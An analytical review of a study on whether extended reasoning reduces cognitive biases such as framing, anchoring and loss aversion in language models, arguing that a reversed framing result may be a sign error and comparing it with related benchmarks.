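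- anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate
- escalation of commitment, or sticking with one's own failing decision
- availability, or judging an event more likely after a recent example
- confirmation bias, or discounting arguments against one's own view

Each item has a control version and a treatment version, which adds or changes the feature that should trigger the bias. The model answers by picking a point on a scale of 7 or 11 options. Each model answered each version ten times at every setting, and the score is

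s = k × (mean treatment answer − mean control answer) / (n − 1),

where n is the number of options. The direction parameter k is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction people show. The magnitude |s| ignores direction.

In Malberg and colleagues' framing items, the model evaluates something based on a metric given in percent. In an invented example, the model might read in the control that a team finishes 80% of its projects on time, and in the treatment that it finishes 20% of them late. Suppose it rates the team 5.8 out of 7 in the control and 3.8 in the treatment. The difference is −2, and dividing by 6 gives −0.33. People also tend to give lower ratings under negative wording, so k must be −1, which makes the score +0.33.

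These items test framing in the strict sense, because both versions state the same fact. But the model only rates one thing and is never offered a gamble, so the items can't show whether loss wording makes a model take more risk. Kraishan nevertheless introduces the effect as the one that reverses people's risk preferences between gains and losses.

The loss-aversion items do pose a risky choice. The model chooses between a sure gain and a gamble with a 50% chance of winning a larger amount and a 50% chance of losing an amount equal to the sure gain.

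### The limit requested and the reasoning done

Kraishan tested seven models from four families in 12,350 calls. The four models with a thinking mode received limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 thinking tokens. All calls went through OpenRouter, a service that forwards them to different companies' models. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens the models actually used per call.

| Model | Limit 0 | Limit 1,024 | Limit 4,096 | Limit 8,192 |
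|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,188 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| Qwen3 (thinking version) | 1,074 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

Only Claude responded to the limit roughly as intended, though it used far fewer tokens than the two larger limits allowed. GPT-5.1 accepts an effort level rather than a token count, so the service converted all three positive limits into an effort level, and the model's reasoning was the same length each time. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 didn't follow the limit at all; 79% of DeepSeek-R1's calls and 52% of Qwen3's exceeded a limit of 1,024 tokens.

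Kraishan related each model's scores to the number of tokens it used rather than to the requested limit. The limit increased eightfold, but the amount of reasoning did not increase eightfold in all four models. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 still produced reasoning at a limit of zero, so Kraishan discarded those answers and used DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Instruct as their non-reasoning counterparts.

Therefore, only the comparisons for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 keep the model weights the same. Even in these comparisons, a model with zero thinking tokens may have reasoned in its visible reply before answering. As Kraishan describes it, the prompt fixed the form of the final answer but did not forbid this.

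### No reliable decline with thinking

Reasoning models had slightly larger bias magnitudes than their non-reasoning counterparts in every family. The average rose from 0.243 to 0.299 in GPT-5.1, from 0.249 to 0.275 in DeepSeek and from 0.287 to 0.301 in Qwen. Across all four families, the difference was +0.031 (95% confidence interval −0.010 to +0.074, p = .157). This is not evidence that reasoning increases bias, but it does make a large average reduction across these 30 items unlikely. The interval for Qwen still includes a fall of 0.046, about a sixth of the non-reasoning model's magnitude.

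More tokens didn't reliably reduce the magnitude either. For Claude, the estimated change was +0.003 per doubling of tokens used (p = .372). GPT-5.1's magnitude rose by 0.008 per doubling (p = .018), but the model used either no tokens or about 117, so this mostly repeats the comparison between thinking on and off.

The evidence on longer reasoning is weaker still. For Qwen3, one analysis estimated that the effect fell by 0.066 with each doubling of reasoning length, more than a fifth of its average magnitude, but this estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = .213). The three token limits above zero barely changed how long Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 reasoned on a given item, so their trends depend on small and largely accidental differences in length. No model averaged more than about 3,400 tokens on any item, so the experiment can't show what much longer reasoning would do.

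### A reversed bias or a reversed sign?

Kraishan's most surprising result is that framing and loss aversion had negative average scores in all seven models, meaning that the models shifted in the opposite direction from people. The table gives the averages over all models and limits, with p-values corrected for testing six biases at once.

| Bias | Mean score | 95% confidence interval | Corrected p |
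|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 | .010 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 | .256 |
| Anchoring | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 | .037 |

Only the framing reversal was statistically reliable. Escalation and confirmation bias also tended to be opposite to the human pattern in every model, but not reliably. Anchoring was the only bias that clearly went in the same direction as in humans.

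A framing score of −0.336 on a seven-point scale means that negative wording raised the ratings by about two points. The models would have rated a team higher if told that it finished 20% of its projects late than if told that it finished 80% on time. Malberg and colleagues had found the usual human pattern on the same benchmark, with an average framing score of +0.41 across 20 models. Kraishan notes the conflict and lists three differences that might explain it: repeated sampling, the small selection of items and the newer models.

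There is a simpler possible explanation in the formulas. In its usual form, Malberg and colleagues' score is

k × (control answer − treatment answer) / (the larger of the two answers),

so they subtract in the opposite order from Kraishan. The invented ratings above, 5.8 for the control and 3.8 for the treatment, give +0.34 under this formula with k = +1. If the same k goes into Kraishan's formula, the score becomes −0.33. Kraishan describes k as the benchmark's own direction parameter, applied as specified, and mentions no change of sign.

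If k went into the new formula unchanged, the reversal is an artefact, and all seven models rated negative descriptions lower, as people do. This is an inference from the two published formulas, and Kraishan's code may correct for the difference between them. But the size of the effect is consistent with a sign error, and so is the agreement among seven models from four developers, since such an error would affect all of them equally.

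Anchoring needs a separate explanation, because the same error might be expected to make its score negative too. An anchor can lie above or below the model's own estimate, so a human-like shift can go in either direction. Malberg and colleagues' full formula can allow for this by measuring each answer's distance from a reference point. Kraishan's formula has no reference point, so the sign of the anchoring score could depend on whether the anchors in the five items were high or low.

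The sign doesn't affect the comparisons of magnitude, but it does affect the interpretation of one result about additional thinking. The signed scores of Claude and GPT-5.1 fell slightly as they used more tokens, by 0.006 and 0.010 respectively per doubling of tokens. Kraishan interprets this as a drift further from human behaviour. If the signs are wrong, the additional thinking made these models slightly more human-like.

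The models Malberg and colleagues tested also reasoned before answering. One prompt let the model discuss the options freely and choose, and a second extracted its choice. Their framing scores show that wording can still substantially affect ratings after prompted reasoning, but without direct answers for comparison, they don't show whether reasoning reduced the effect.

### When a firm preference counts as bias

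The loss-aversion score has a different problem, which is that the control and treatment versions offer the same two options and differ only in which comes first. A model that prefers the sure gain both times has to move from one end of the scale to the other, and this shift counts as loss aversion, scoring up to +1. A model that prefers the gamble both times scores as low as −1. One that always picks the first option scores 0 and appears unbiased.

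Kraishan describes any systematic shift between the two versions as sensitivity to an irrelevant feature of the prompt. This interpretation is backwards for loss aversion, because a large shift shows that the model chose the same option after the order changed, while a model that responds only to the order can score 0. An expected-value maximiser would show the largest possible shift on nearly every item.

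The direction of its preference would depend on the size of the prize. Let the sure gain be a, and let the gamble win m × a or lose a with equal probability. (Malberg and colleagues write λ for m, but λ means loss aversion here.) The gamble's expected value is

(m × a − a) / 2 = a × (m − 1) / 2,

which is greater than a only if m is above 3. Malberg and colleagues require only that m be above 2, although they describe the gamble as more profitable on average. If the sure gain is $100,000 and m is 2.5, the gamble averages $75,000, so a model that takes the sure gain is maximising expected value but gets a score for loss aversion.

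Someone who departs from expected value only because of loss aversion takes the gamble when m is above 2 + λ. If λ is 2, the prize must be more than four times the sure gain. This person and an expected-value maximiser then choose differently only when m is between 3 and 4, and even there a refusal could reflect ordinary risk aversion or the certainty effect, because the alternative is certain. The coin tosses in *Sparks of Rationality* avoid this ambiguity because the alternative was to win or lose nothing.

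The wide confidence interval for loss aversion suggests that the five items didn't all produce the same preference. Kraishan reports no scores for individual items, but four scores of about −0.9 and one of about +0.65 would closely match the reported mean, test statistic and interval. With those scores, the models would have taken the gamble in four items and the sure gain in one on Kraishan's reading of the signs, or the opposite if the signs are reversed.

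Models that follow expected value could produce either pattern if m was above 3 in some items and below 3 in others. Kraishan hypothesises that a risk-neutral maximiser would produce the negative average. Comparing m in the five items with the models' choices would test this directly.

### What the null result could be hiding

A firm preference counts as a large bias, so thinking could improve a model's choices and still raise its average bias magnitude. Suppose thinking reduced the framing magnitude from 0.34 to 0.24 but made choices about the gambles more consistent, raising the loss-aversion magnitude from 0.59 to 0.79. The average over the six biases would then rise by about 0.017, even though the effect of wording had fallen by almost a third. That increase is well within the interval Kraishan found.

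Testing each bias separately would avoid the problem, and Kraishan found no reliable trend with token count for any of the six biases. But each test has only five independent items. After the correction for six tests, even the strongest trend needs a t statistic of about 4.9 to be significant, so the trend would have to be almost identical across items. The tests could easily miss a modest reduction in the framing effect.

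Kraishan also tested a targeted instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering. It lowered the anchoring score on all five items, by an average of 0.015 (p = .057), but Kraishan didn't test it on framing or loss aversion. Repeating "20% late" would probably do little to reduce framing effects. A closer equivalent for framing would be to restate the figure as "80% on time". Zhang and colleagues found that a similar step, putting probabilities into a standard form, made advice more consistent.

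### Framing problems with a right answer

Kraishan contrasts these results with *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025), which reports that reasoning models resisted framing better than similar models, without comparable gains on other biases. The study tested 45 models on eight biases and collected more than 2.8 million responses. Its resistance score is 1 minus the share of biased answers, so a higher score means less bias. The table compares reasoning models with chat models of the same size and family. It includes the "prospect theory" items, which are the closest the study comes to testing loss aversion.

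| Chat model | Reasoning model | Framing resistance | Prospect-theory resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 0.602 → 0.818 | 0.664 → 0.774 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | DeepSeek-R1, Qwen 32B version | 0.602 → 0.865 | 0.664 → 0.722 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1, Qwen 14B version | 0.365 → 0.826 | 0.645 → 0.677 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1, Llama 8B version | 0.415 → 0.705 | 0.512 → 0.573 |
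| Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1, Llama 70B version | 0.697 → 0.717 | 0.635 → 0.693 |

The figures support the claim about framing, but QwQ-32B did better than Qwen2.5-32B on all eight biases, not only framing. Resistance to judging people by stereotypes rose from 0.401 to 0.587, nearly as large a gain as for framing. Across all the models, whether a model could reason accounted for 21.5% of the variation in framing resistance and 3.8% of the variation on the prospect-theory items. Both relationships were statistically significant.

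The DeepSeek models in this test are smaller Qwen and Llama models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, whereas Kraishan tested the full model. Reasoning training wasn't necessary for high resistance, since the conversational GPT-4.1 scored 0.810 on framing, close to QwQ-32B.

The framing items may explain much of the difference from Kraishan. In the printed example, one surgeon has an 11% mortality rate and another has an 83% success rate. The first surgeon is better, because 11% mortality means 89% success. Step-by-step reasoning suits this task because both descriptions appear in the same prompt and a model can compare them with a single subtraction.

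In Malberg and colleagues' framing items, the model sees only one description and gives a rating. It can work out that 20% late means 80% on time, but it cannot calculate whether that deserves a 4 or a 6. Reasoning could therefore help on Knipper and colleagues' items and do little on Kraishan's, even if it works in the same way on both. The disease problem is an intermediate case, because restating the programmes shows that the descriptions match but still leaves the programmes tied.

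Knipper and colleagues' method of classifying answers adds some uncertainty. Their program searched each reply for the answer options and for positive or negative words nearby. A long reply that weighs both options gives such a program more chances to pick the wrong one. Replies unrelated to either the biased or the unbiased answer also count as resistance to bias, because only biased answers lower the score.

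The prospect-theory items give even less information about loss aversion. The printed example offers a choice between a sure 100 coins and a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble averages 150 coins, and Knipper and colleagues count taking the sure 100 as biased. Under Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, a typical person would take the sure 100, valuing it at 57.5 and the gamble at 46.3. But removing loss aversion, by reducing the parameter λ from 2.25 to 1, raises the gamble's value to only 56.3, so the same person would still refuse it. A reasoning model that accepts this gamble may therefore differ from people mainly in how it treats probabilities and certainty.
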